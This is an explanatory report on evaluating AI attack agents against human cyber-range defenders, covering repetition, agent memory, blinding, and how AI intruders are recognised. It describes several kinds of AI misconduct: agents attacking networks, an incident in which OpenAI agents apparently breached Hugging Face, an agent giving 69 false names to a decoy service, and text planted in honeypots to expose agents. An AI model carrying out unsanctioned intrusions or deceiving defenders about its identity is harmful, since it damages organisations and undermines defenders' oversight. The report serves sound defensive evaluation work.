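# Learning effects and blinding when human defenders face repeated AI attack runs

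## How AI attack runs against human defenders work, and why repetition matters

Organisations have long tested the security of their computer networks by hiring friendly attackers, called the red team, to break in. The defenders, or blue team, watch the network, detect the intrusion and try to stop it. These tests often take place on a cyber range, an isolated practice network where an attack can't harm outsiders. In a growing number of tests, the attacker is an AI agent. This is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that receives a written goal and hacking tools and carries out the intrusion largely by itself. Here, "AI attacker" means the model together with its instructions and tools. A run is one complete attack attempt from a fresh start, and an encounter is a run as a given defending team experiences it.

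When live people defend the range, the outcome of a run depends on them as much as on the agent. The defenders also change between runs, even if the agent does not, which makes repeated runs hard to interpret.

### The course of a session

Few published tests have put human defenders up against an automated attacker and documented the session closely. In one of them, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026), five people with experience in log analysis were asked to defend a network on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. The attacker, a tool called Lore, has no language model. It picks its moves with a mix of machine-learning models and hand-written rules, so the study is useful for understanding the defenders' side of a session but provides little evidence of how an AI attacker behaves.

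The network had 37 virtual machines in four subnets behind a shared firewall and represented an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and stores salaries. Simulated employees sent e-mails, opened files and logged in to remote desktops, because ordinary work also sets off alarms and an empty network would be too easy to defend. With them active, the average rate of false alerts per attack step roughly doubled, from 1.7% to 3.3%.

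The attacker needs a starting point and a goal. Lore began on a machine with no monitoring software that the defenders could neither see nor access, so they could contain the intruder but not remove it. It took the fastest path to a payroll machine in one setting and explored more freely in the other. Tests of AI attackers work similarly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, runs a range called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts on an attack machine with network access but no login credentials, and it has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator account in the research part of the network. An attacker's success depends on where it starts, and a mistake in the router settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

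Defenders see an attacker only through the traces it leaves. In the Swedish study, software on the machines sent log events to a central database, rules flagged the suspicious ones, and the participants saw the result on a dashboard. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) describe the same limitation in *BlueSTAR*, for which they built an automated defender and tested it on two live ranges. The defender sees the data that machines report but has to infer how far the attacker has got, and it learns whether a countermeasure worked only from later data.

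The actions defenders can take against an intrusion vary a lot between tests. Nyberg and colleagues gave defenders a simple web form with two options, switching a machine off or blocking traffic between it and the other subnets. The automated defender of Boboila and colleagues could also cancel stolen credentials, delete accounts and end an attacker's login session. Nearly all of these measures also hurt the organisation, which can't use a mail server that is off, for example. Some tests also give defenders time to prepare. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), where AI agents did the defending, the defender had 30 minutes to inspect and harden the network before the attacker started.

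A session ends when time runs out, when the attacker reaches its goal, or when the testers see no further progress. The Swedish sessions lasted two hours because Lore needed about that long to reach its goals in an undefended network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stopped one uncapped session after 6 hours and 53 minutes because the attacker had gone idle. The time limit can change the results. On Zero Energy, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, so at least half of those runs would have failed under an eight-hour limit.

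### What testers measure

Tests usually measure whether the attacker reached its goal, whether the defenders detected it, and how long they took to contain it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report all three for one session. The defender detected the attacker within 32 minutes and had fully contained it by minute 48, and the attacker took over no machines. Many tests also measure partial progress, such as the number of machines the attacker controls or the number of flags (short strings that the testers have planted) it has found. The testers also need a record of what the attacker did so that they can check the defenders' account against it. Lore kept such a log of its own successes and failures.

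Partial measures are useful because a yes-or-no result can hide most of what happened. In another scenario from the same study, the attacker took control of the network's central directory with or without a defender present. With a defender, however, it needed 12 hours and 9 minutes instead of 4 hours and 11 minutes, and it controlled 6 machines instead of 11. This matters in repeated encounters because a team can lose twice but still find the intruder much sooner the second time.

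Boboila and colleagues fold speed, damage and disruption into one score. At each moment *t* they compute

R(t) = P(t) · M(t) · (1 − 0.2 · D(t)).

P starts at 1 and falls as the attacker gains access to machines and accounts. M falls when the attacker damages something the organisation's mission depends on. D rises when defenders isolate or restart machines the attacker was not on, and the factor 0.2 caps that penalty at a fifth of the score. The final score is the average of R over the whole session, so a defender who stops the intrusion at once scores higher than one who lets it run for ten minutes, even if both finish with a clean network.

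The choice of measure can decide who looks good. Nyberg and colleagues charged the defenders for every machine the attacker held and for every machine the defenders themselves shut down or cut off. Against the wandering version of Lore, the human defenders ran up an average cost of 2,875, where doing nothing cost 10,875. Against the version that went straight for the payroll machine, they averaged 2,956 and doing nothing cost 2,883. In that second case people did reduce the damage from the attack, to 2,141, but their countermeasures cost another 815. (With two people in the first group and three in the second, these averages are rough.)

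### Most published tests have no human defenders

Many published tests of AI attackers, including those in AISI's 2026 reports, leave out live defenders. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* noted that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI described its ranges in the same terms in July. Zero Energy, which followed in December, is much harder to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its machines also had automated protection, but Help Net Security reports that nobody was monitoring the network and that neither people nor AI agents responded to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*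 (2026) quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results give no evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team."

### Why one run says little

Language models produce their output partly by chance, so the same agent with the same instructions on the same network can attack differently each time. An early difference, such as which machine it scans first, can change the rest of the run.

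AISI's April results show how much repetition matters even with no defender present. Its range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. If its true success rate was 30%, two testers who each ran it once would get opposite results 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Ten runs are better, but 3 successes in 10 are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The next month AISI reported 6 successes in 10 for Mythos Preview on the same range, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Chance alone could explain the difference, but so could a change in the model or the settings.

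Variation between runs is a smaller problem when an agent nearly always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The same consistency can't be assumed against human defenders, because differences in skill between teams add a second source of variation. If one team beats the agent once, nobody can tell whether the team was good or the agent had an unlucky run. To separate the two, testers need several teams and several runs against each.

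Using a new team for every run would keep defenders from learning between runs, but it is rarely practical. Ten runs against fresh teams of four would take 40 skilled people, and comparing two attackers this way would take 80. The Swedish study covered 134 two-hour sessions, about 30 for each type of automated defender, but had only five human participants. Long runs require even more people. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and a human team facing an attack of that length would need to work in shifts. So testers who want enough runs will usually have to bring the same people back.

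### What a reset restores

Testers can reset both the network and the AI attacker between runs. Nyberg and colleagues saved a snapshot of their whole network, restored it before each session, and waited half an hour for the machines to settle. An AI attacker begins its tenth run in the same state as its first if the testers keep the same model version and instructions and erase any notes the agent made. Its behaviour will still vary between runs, but only by chance.

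The defenders can't be restored from a snapshot. After one session they know where the payroll machine is, which alerts the simulated employees set off all day, and how the dashboard works. They may also remember that the intruder began with a noisy scan. Knowing the network and the dashboard would help them against any attacker (the general practice effect), while remembering the scan would help only against this one (attacker-specific learning). SimSpace's *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that teams improve with repeated exercises, but SimSpace is a range vendor and the data come from its own customers, so they may not be reliable.

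The calculation above treats every run as a toss of the same coin, but if the defenders improve, the odds change between runs. Suppose an agent reaches its goal in all of its first five encounters with a team and in two of the next five. Its overall success rate is 70%, which describes neither how it did against the team at first nor how it did once the team had experience. More runs with the same team would make the 70% look more precise without making its meaning clearer. A first-contact result, against defenders who have never met the attacker, is a different quantity from a repeated-contact result.

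Testers can reset AI defenders as well as AI attackers, which avoids the problem of defenders learning between runs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used AI agents on both sides, and on the simpler networks the defending agents cost between about $1 and $63 per session. In principle, testers could repeat each pairing as often as their budget allowed, with neither side remembering earlier runs, though for the two more complex and realistic networks the paper reports one defended session for each pairing of scenario and defending model. Such a test can't show how people would have done, because people may differ from AI agents in skill and also remember earlier runs. In the 12-hour session, the defending agent changed the passwords of the whole network but left the factory passwords on its own monitoring system. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in the logs, and used them. A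 human team that lost this way would probably secure the monitoring system next time, but a reset agent would not remember the loss and could repeat the mistake.

When human defenders face repeated attack runs, the results can depend on what they learned in earlier runs and on what they know or guess about the attacker. Defenders who believe they face an AI agent may watch for different things and respond differently. These two effects are hard to separate in practice because, even if testers don't tell a team what it is facing, each run against the same attacker gives the team another chance to work it out.

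## What defenders learn from meeting the same attacker again

A team may do better in its fifth session than in its first because it has had more general practice, because it has learned how that particular attacker behaves, or both. Each lowers the attacker's success rate, so a tester who watches only one team face one attacker can't tell which caused the improvement.

Which kinds of learning an estimate should include depends on where the result will be applied. A bank may want to know how its staff would fare against an AI attacker they have never faced. The staff already know their own network and tools, so the estimate should include the benefit of practice. Test teams still learning the dashboard would make the attacker look too strong. The estimate should exclude attacker-specific learning, because the bank's staff would have none. If the same attacker has already hit the bank four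 times, the estimate should include both kinds of learning.

### A final session against an unfamiliar attacker

Testers can separate the effect of practice from the effect of knowing a particular attacker by changing the attacker in the last session. The teams face attacker A several times, then attacker B, with the same network, tools, starting point and goal. Gains from practice should carry over to B, but knowledge of A should mostly stop helping.

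One group of teams isn't enough for this, because B may simply be a harder or easier opponent than A. Three groups that all finish against B solve that problem. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Earlier sessions | Minutes to contain B in the final session |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Five against A | 40 |
| Five against B | 25 |

Practice against a different attacker saved teams 20 minutes, which is the general practice effect. Practice against B itself saved another 15, which is attacker-specific learning. B's difficulty doesn't affect either estimate because every group faces B. If testers had followed only the teams that met B throughout, they would have seen the time fall from 60 minutes to 25 without being able to tell how much of the 35-minute drop came from each effect.

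Attackers can be unfamiliar to different degrees, though. If A and B run on the same language model with different instructions, they may share habits, and some knowledge of A will then still work against B and be counted as general practice. Even quite different attackers can have something in common. *Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) describes simulations where software defenders trained against several types of attacker scored better on average, and what they learned carried over to types they had not met. People may transfer more or less of what they learn than these programs did.

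Earlier experience can also do harm. A team that expects the noisy scan it has seen five times may wait for it while a quieter intruder moves through the network. If the teams that practised against A had needed 70 minutes to contain B, their experience would have made them slower than beginners, and that one figure would combine the practice effect with the effect of the false expectation.

### One fast attacker and one wandering attacker

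Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, measured how people improve against a repeated attacker in a laboratory game. They recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played a security analyst defending seven machines in three subnets. The attacker tried to reach an operational server by taking administrator control of machines along the way, and the defender lost points for every machine the attacker controlled.

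At each step the player saw a table of machines with recent suspicious activity, which left out some of what the attacker did. The player then either monitored the whole network or picked one machine to analyse, clear of an intrusion or restore. The screen then showed the points lost.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two scripted attackers. Beeline knows the network in advance and takes the direct route to the operational server. Meander starts without that knowledge and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before it moves on. Everyone first played a ten-step practice game against each attacker, but the two behave almost identically for the first ten steps, so the practice revealed little about how they differ. Participants then played seven 25-step episodes, always against their assigned attacker and from the same starting state.

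| Average per episode | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.12 | 34.76 |
| Most points the attacker can take from a passive defender | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps needed to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Beeline did more damage than Meander on every measure, but the people who faced it improved. Their losses and number of disruptions fell over the seven episodes, while neither changed reliably for the Meander group. Recovery time showed no clear trend for either group, so the Beeline group seems to have got better at keeping the attacker away from the server, but not at recovering once it got there.

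Prebot and colleagues sorted participants' actions into three types: reactive actions repair a machine after the attacker has taken it, proactive actions block a move in advance, and passive actions only gather information. Over the episodes, participants played less reactively and more proactively. The rise in proactive play was statistically significant against Beeline and fell just short of significance against Meander. Participants who played more proactively also tended to lose fewer points (a correlation of 0.66), but this is partly a result of the coding, because the researchers counted an action as proactive if it prevented a machine from being taken or repeated an earlier success.

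Participants did learn, but the effect was modest compared with the differences between them. The episode number accounted for about 2% of the variation in the Beeline group's losses and 8% of the variation in disruptions. Some participants defended well throughout, and others spent most of their moves watching.

A tester who had stopped after one episode would have concluded that Beeline was clearly the more dangerous attacker. By the end of the session, the defenders facing Beeline had roughly caught up with those facing Meander. If the two scripts had been competing AI products, the measured gap between them would have depended on how often each defender had faced them.

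### Whether the learning was specific to Beeline

The difference between the groups may reflect attacker-specific learning. Both groups used the same screen on the same network for the same number of steps, so if the participants had only been getting used to the game, both groups should have improved. Prebot and colleagues attribute the difference to the attackers' routes, with Beeline easier to anticipate because it takes a more consistent route through fewer machines.

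The experiment can't separate what participants learned about their attacker from what they learned about the network, because each person met only one attacker on a network that never changed. Any attacker had to take the same path to the operational server. Learning to guard that path would help against every attacker, but it would help more against one that heads straight down the path than against one that wanders. A general lesson could therefore have shown up mainly in the Beeline group's scores.

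Meander also left less room for improvement. Defenders facing it lost about 35 points per episode on average, while those facing Beeline lost about 56 and so had more points to save, as Prebot and colleagues acknowledge. As a share of what a passive defender would have lost, though, the averages are practically the same, at 35% for each attacker. The Meander group may also have learned a little that went undetected. Its disruptions fell, but the drop missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

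The participants were mostly beginners. Only 12 of the 120 had both more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field. Beginners have the most to gain from general practice, so professionals might improve less overall, with a larger share of their improvement coming from learning about the attacker. The data provide little evidence on this. Participants with more of a security background lost slightly more points than the others, possibly because they spent more moves on analysis. The study also took a single sitting of about 47 minutes, whereas a live team may have days between sessions to forget what it saw, or to write it down and plan for it.

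An eighth episode, with half of the Beeline group facing Meander and half of the Meander group facing Beeline, could have largely settled whether the learning was general. It would have been general if people with seven episodes against Meander had then done as well against Beeline as the people who had faced it all along. The study does show that a few encounters with a fixed attacker are enough to change the measured result, and that the change can differ a lot between attackers.

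### Attackers that adapt to the defender

Beeline and Meander followed fixed scripts, so whatever the participants learned about them stayed true. Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, tested what happens when the attacker responds to the defender. They had 927 Americans play 100 rounds of a much simpler game on Mechanical Turk. In each round the defender chose whether to watch the network, and the attacker chose whether to hack it. The defender lost 2 points for watching when no hack came, and 10 for not watching when one did. A defender who was watching when a hack came had a 65% chance of winning 10 points and otherwise lost 10.

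Each participant started with 200 points and met one of three attackers. The random attacker hacked half the time. The minimax attacker hacked in 2 of every 15 rounds on average, a rate chosen to give the defender the same expected result whatever they did. The adaptive attacker calculated how often the defender had watched so far and made the move that would be best if that rate continued.

| Attacker | Average final points | Best attainable | Shortfall |
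|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 250 | 94 |
| Adaptive | 132 | 395.5 | 263.5 |
| Minimax | 67 | 66.7 | 0 |

Which attacker was hardest depends on the measure. In raw points, the minimax attacker did the most damage, and participants did best against the random one. Compared with what a perfect defender could have scored, participants fell short by far the most against the adaptive attacker. Moisan and Gonzalez's subtitle describes adaptive attackers as more challenging than random ones. This is true of average points, but the difference is much more striking in the shortfall from a perfect defender's score. In a live range, nobody knows the best attainable result, so testers have only raw scores.

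Against the random attacker, the best policy is to watch in every round. Participants moved towards it over time, watching in 82% of rounds on average. They had nothing to learn from the minimax attacker. Against the adaptive attacker, the best policy is to switch between the two options in a precise pattern, because the attacker's next move depends on the defender's past ones. Participants switched more often against this attacker, in 36% of rounds compared with 14% against the random attacker, but they never came close to the right pattern.

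Uncertainty about payoffs lowered participants' scores against the adaptive attacker but made no significant difference against the random one. Participants who saw a fixed payoff for watching during a hack averaged 163 against the adaptive attacker and 159 against the random one. Those who knew only that they might win or lose, without the odds, averaged 107 against the adaptive attacker. Defenders in a live intrusion rarely know how likely a countermeasure is to work, so they are closer to the second group. Otherwise the game is very different from a cyber range. It took about five minutes, and participants chose between two buttons labelled A and B.

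The same thing happens when people attack and a program defends. In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues asked 304 people to attack a network of five machines for 50 rounds while a program turned some machines into decoys. One program always protected the same two machines. The attackers worked this out early and averaged 612 points out of a possible 750. A second program chose its decoys at random with fixed odds, and the attackers averaged 248, although the best policy would have earned about 447. A third chose its decoys based on what had worked before, and the attackers averaged 173.

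Some of that gap was there from the start, because a defence that never changes is easy to beat anyway. The learning defence gained a clear advantage over the one with fixed odds only after at least 20 rounds, so testers who compare an attacker that learns with one that doesn't could miss the difference entirely if each team meets each attacker only three or four times.

The evidence on network attackers is similar. In *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker that chooses its moves by recalling how similar situations turned out, a standard model of how people learn from experience. The experiment had no human defenders, but its results suggested that this attacker could be harder to stop than an efficient one with a fixed plan. In the subtitle of a later paper with the same main title, Du, Prébot and colleagues (2025) similarly claim that "cognitive"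 attackers are more challenging for defenders than "strategic" ones.

An AI attacker built on a language model falls between a fixed script and an attacker that learns. It adapts a great deal within a run, as when the agent responded to the defenders' new passwords by finding them in the monitoring system's logs, but it adapts between runs only if something carries over. A team that meets a freshly reset agent for the fifth time faces an opponent that reacts to its moves but has no memory of the first four sessions. The team may learn the agent's habits, much as Prebot and colleagues' participants seem to have learned Beeline's route, but it can't expect the agent to repeat itself exactly, because the agent's behaviour also varies by chance.

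### When the attacker changes during the session

In the Beeline experiment, any change over time had to come from the defenders because the script stayed the same. We can't assume that if the attacker is learning too. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 Mechanical Turk workers from software and IT services defend a simulated six-node cloud system for 40 rounds. Each round, the participant picked one node to protect and the attacker picked one to attack. The attacker was a deep Q-network, a program that learns by trial and error which moves work best.

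Such a program begins by trying moves at random and relies more and more on what has worked. It moved at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds, 32% in the next ten, then 16%, and 8% in the last ten. Participants therefore faced an attacker that moved mostly at random at the start and purposefully by the end. A 40-round average describes an attacker that moved at random about 30% of the time, which was true for only a short stretch in the middle of the session.

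The average also did not show how the comparison between people and software changed over the rounds. Aref and colleagues ran two automated defenders against the same kind of attacker. The human groups protected more data than the programs in the first ten rounds, less in rounds 11 to 20, and more again from round 21 onwards. These gaps were small, the results overlapped at every stage, and the comparison is only descriptive. Scores could differ only slightly in any case, because the attacker could take at most one node per round.

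Of the 80 participants, 40 played a version of the game that showed them payoffs and results, and 40 played a version that also showed forecasts of where the attack might go next. The forecasts made no reliable difference. Average protection was 0.859 with them and 0.853 without. Aref and colleagues did not assign people to the versions at random. They posted the versions as separate tasks on the same morning, and each worker played the one whose listing they accepted. The two groups may therefore have differed from the start, and with 40 people in each, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

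After a successful defence, participants in the study chose the same node again in 36% of cases with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they returned to it in only 13% and 8% of cases, below the 17% expected from random choice among six nodes. The automated defenders showed no such pattern. Aref and colleagues point out that a simple rule of thumb, staying after a win and moving after a loss, would produce the same behaviour. A defender can follow that rule without learning anything about the attacker, so a change in a team's tactics is weak evidence that it has learned how its opponent works.

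Aref and colleagues recommend reporting results by stage alongside the overall score. For repeated attack runs, that means giving separate results for the first encounter with every team, then the second, and so on, before averaging anything. Readers can then see any trend across encounters, but not whether the attacker or the defenders caused it.

### What the attacker keeps between runs

Testers can tell whether a trend comes from the attacker or the defenders only if they control what the attacker carries from one run to the next. With an AI agent, they can do this by copying, saving or deleting its memory.

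The simplest arrangement is a full reset before each run. Any steady change over a series of encounters must then come from the defenders or the test conditions. Full resets are hard to guarantee because the model or its settings may change between sessions. Such a change is one possible reason why AISI's two sets of runs on the same range had different results. People can also carry information across a reset. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the agents were supposed to work without human help but occasionally paused in long sessions to wait for instructions. A tester who replies to a paused agent remembers the previous runs and can give it a hint based on them.

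Alternatively, the agent may keep notes. It might record which machines were worth attacking, which passwords worked and how quickly the defenders reacted. Now both sides learn, and their gains can cancel out. Suppose testers save a copy of the agent with its notes after five encounters and try every pairing (the figures are again invented):

| Attacker's success rate | Team new to the attacker | Team that has met it five times |
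|---|---|---|
| Agent without notes | 70% | 40% |
| Agent with notes | 85% | 60% |

The defenders' experience cut the success rate of the agent without notes by 30 points, and adding the notes recovered 20 of those points. The ordinary series of encounters, which runs from the top left of the table to the bottom right, shows only the net drop from 70% to 60%. The attacker's side of the table is easy to fill, since testers can start as many copies of the saved agent as they like. The defenders' side is harder, because every further session adds to a team's experience, so each team can supply only one clean result at the sixth encounter.

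Resetting the network between sessions can also give an agent that keeps notes an unrealistic advantage. If testers restore the range from a snapshot, every password the defenders changed during the last session goes back to its old value, and an agent that wrote down the old passwords can log in with them. At a real company, the password changes would have been permanent. Testers who let the agent keep notes should therefore either keep the defenders' repairs in place or remove from the notes anything that only the reset made useful again.

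A third possibility is that the people behind the attacker revise it between sessions. If the defenders keep catching the agent because of its noisy scans, a red team will want to tell it to be quieter. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues regard it as an open question whether instructions alone can make such agents evade detection realistically. Whether or not the revision works, the defenders' next session is their first encounter with a new version, though some of what they learned about the old one may still apply. Testers who revise the agent need to record the version used in each run and keep the old version, because running it again against an experienced team is the only direct way to tell whether a better result came from the revision.

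Whether the attacking agent should keep its memory between runs depends on the threat the test is meant to represent. An intruder who repeatedly returns to the same company would keep notes and improve its tools, so a test without memory would understate the danger. But when many unconnected criminals attack a company with the same off-the-shelf agent, its defenders gain experience with every attack while each new criminal starts from nothing. Testing a fully reset agent against an increasingly experienced team is a fair model of that situation.

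## How recognisable an AI attacker is

Defenders can use what they learned about an attacker only if they notice that it has come back. They may also recognise that an attacker they have never met is a machine rather than a person, or an AI agent rather than an ordinary script. A signature is any feature of an attacker's activity that makes either kind of recognition possible.

| What the defenders recognise | What they need for it | Effect on a test |
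|---|---|---|
| The attacker is automated | Some experience of scans and scripts | Small, if every attacker in the trial uses automated tools |
| The attacker is an AI agent | Some idea of how language models behave | Defenders may know what they face from the first session |
| It is the same agent as last time | An earlier session against it | Defenders can apply what they learned about it |

Defenders can recognise a particular attacker without realising that it is an AI agent. For example, a team may recognise an intruder because it always starts with the web server. A team may also identify an AI agent within minutes while knowing nothing about that agent's habits. This second case makes blinding difficult, since blinding means keeping defenders from knowing which type of attacker a session contains. Resetting the agent or using a fresh team doesn't help if the defenders already know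 what to look for from their own work with chatbots or coding agents.

### Telling an AI agent from a script

Automation is often easy to spot. Researchers record intruders' behaviour with honeypots, which are decoy machines left open to attack. In an example from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a visitor logged in to a honeypot with the password 123123, ran two commands and left after about eight seconds. Its connection software identified itself as a program written in the Go language, not as a normal client. The analyst took both details as signs of a bot.

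In Netwrix's *System logs* (2026), Dan Piazza argues that a well-written script can produce all the usual supposed signs of an AI agent: moving fast, correcting failed commands almost instantly, wasting few steps and filling the logs. The tool sqlmap, for example, tries variations of an input until one works, which looks much like an agent fixing its own errors. Netwrix has a commercial reason to play down behavioural signs, because it sells software that flags unauthorised changes whoever made them, but ordinary tools do behave in some of the same ways as AI agents.

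A fast reply suggests that no person is typing, but not that the attacker is an AI agent, which may well be slower than a script. When Reworr and Volkov tested their own agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), the agents took 1.2 seconds on average to respond, while the bots that attacked their honeypot from the internet averaged 0.67 seconds. Response speed is even less useful for recognising an AI attacker on a range where a human red team also launches automated scanners.

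How much an AI attacker does in parallel depends heavily on the harness, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands. An agent may request four checks in a single step, but the harness decides whether they run at once or one after another (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026, *Say Shibboleth*). The same model can therefore look like several intruders in one harness and like a single patient intruder in another.

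Mistakes can be stronger evidence that an attacker is an AI, because some are hard to imagine from a person or a script. Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy service that admitted visitors only if they stated which language model they were running. One agent, driven by xAI's Grok 4.6, contacted it 123 times under 69 different names and gave its real one once. Most mistakes are less distinctive, and normal networks don't have a service that requires visitors to name their model.

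### Text planted for a language model

A more direct way to expose an AI agent is to plant instructions that a language model may follow but a script should ignore. Reworr and Volkov did this on ten internet addresses for about three months, hiding the instructions in the login message, the output of common commands and some files.

The planted text was meant to distinguish AI agents from scripts, but a person could follow its instructions too, so the researchers also measured response times. Their own agents had typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people need several seconds to read and type.

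Reworr and Volkov found 8 possible AI agents among 8,130,731 interaction attempts with their honeypot. One had a median reply time of about 1.7 seconds and followed the planted instruction, so it passed both checks. Another also followed the instruction but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they thought it was probably a human. These figures come from the early days of AI attackers, so they are weak evidence of how common such attackers are now. The honeypot could also have missed any agent that read the planted instruction and ignored it.

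Newer agents are more suspicious of such text. Pasquini and colleagues ran five 2026 models against a server with planted text asking for the model's name. None gave its real name in 30 runs. The researchers could judge the agent's reaction in 21 of those runs, and in all 21 the agent identified the text as an attempt to manipulate it. In 12 of the 21, it also called the server a trap.

The agents still responded to the planted text by sending something to the requested address 27 times, even if it was blank or false. A script would not have reacted this way, so a defender who only wants to know whether a language model is present could learn it from that. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky use planted material to disrupt the attacker as well as expose it. In a trial, though, planted text can also change the attacker's behaviour by alerting it that somebody is watching,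 and the result then no longer describes the attacker that the testers set out to measure.

### How well software sorts intruders

Software can sort intruders into types from ordinary session records, without planted text. In an experiment completed in April 2026, a honeypot collected 281,621 sessions over two months, and eight machine-learning programs tried to sort them into scripted password guessing, human intruders, and AI-assisted intruders. The programs used 24 features of each session, including timing, login attempts and the commands that followed.

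The best two reached a macro F1 of 0.809. F1 combines two questions about a program's verdicts. Precision is the share of the sessions it labels "human" that really are human, and recall is the share of all human sessions that it finds. F1 is then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for a perfect program and falls towards 0 if either part is poor. Macro F1 is the plain average over the three types, so the rare types count as much as the common one. This matters a lot here, because scripted sessions outnumbered human ones by about 6,231 to 1. A program could call every person a script and lose almost nothing in ordinary accuracy.

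That ratio also means there were at most about 45 human sessions. Every session the programs labelled "human" was human, so precision was 1. But the best F1 for human sessions, in a test that held out one session at a time, was 0.732, which implies a recall of about 58%. The programs therefore labelled roughly four in ten human sessions as something else. With so few human sessions, another group of intruders might have given a quite different figure.

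AI-assisted sessions were easier to identify, with an F1 above 0.888 for the top three programs. However, these sessions used PentestGPT and ChatGPT, so a person may have made some of the decisions. The scripted sessions all came from a password-guessing tool, and guessing passwords is very different from exploring a machine. A human red team and an AI attacker with the same goal would probably be harder to tell apart. The programs were also trained on labelled examples, whereas live defenders see a dashboard of alerts and have to form their own view of what an AI attacker looks like.

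### Why a guess is easier in a trial

An ordinary company can rarely be sure that an intruder is an AI agent, because so few intruders are. Suppose a pattern appears in 60% of sessions with an AI attacker and 30% of other sessions. If one intruder in a million is an AI agent, as in Reworr and Volkov's data, seeing the pattern raises the chance that the intruder is an AI agent to about two in a million. In a trial where half the sessions contain an AI attacker, the same pattern raises the chance from 50% to 67%. A pattern too weak to identify an AI attacker on the open internet can therefore be enough to unblind a defender in a trial.

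Proving that an attacker is an AI takes much longer. In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had likely carried it out. That was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Netwrix puts OpenAI's confirmation five days after the disclosure. Hugging Face used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 logged actions.

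Unlike OpenAI, the defenders at Hugging Face couldn't check OpenAI's systems. The delay therefore shows how long it took to establish who was responsible, and the defenders may have suspected an AI agent much earlier.

### Whether people get better at spotting bots

The best evidence on whether people learn to recognise AI opponents comes from social media. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a purpose-built platform with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to spread opinions while avoiding an automatic bot detector. Each day the participants reported accounts they thought were bots. They could earn a bonus for accuracy, but nobody told them whether their reports were right.

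The participants did not measurably improve. On the first day they made only five reports, all wrong. From the second day their F1 stayed about level, and a regression of F1 on day showed no significant trend. Only 86 of the 225 participants were active, 32 of them every day, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

People who directed more of their likes and follows at bots were better at identifying them. La Gatta and colleagues interpret this as learning from direct experience, but the data can't rule out that people who were already good at spotting bots sought them out to check. Receiving likes from bots was also associated with better detection, while gaining bot followers was not, possibly because a like gave people more reason to look at the account behind it.

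Reports were more reliable when several people made them. An account that one participant reported was a bot 47% of the time, compared with 63% for two reports and 86% for four, although only seven accounts had four. Members of a defending team can share their suspicions during a session, so a team may recognise an AI attacker when no single member would feel confident.

The experiment's findings apply only partly to network defence. Its participants looked for bots among hundreds of accounts, most of them belonging to people, whereas a defending team usually deals with one intruder at a time. Participants judged posts and likes, while defenders judge logs. The bots had also been trained to evade a detection program, not people. The two settings are most alike in that people get no feedback on whether they identified an AI correctly. Defenders in a range test find out whether a countermeasure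 worked, which helps them learn how an attacker operates, but they don't find out what kind of attacker it was unless the testers tell them. The study gives some reason to think that exposure alone won't teach people to identify AI attackers quickly, but it doesn't show how many they would recognise from the start.

### How alike an agent's runs are

A team can recognise a returning agent only if the agent's runs resemble one another more than they resemble other attackers' runs. Vendors of practice ranges tend to stress how much AI agents vary. In August 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced AI-driven attacks for its training range. According to CNews' *На онлайн-полигоне Standoff Defend можно будет отрабатывать защиту от управляемых ИИ-атак*, a conventional scenario follows the same course each time it runs, and only the traces change. The company's AI agents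 can take different routes depending on what they find.

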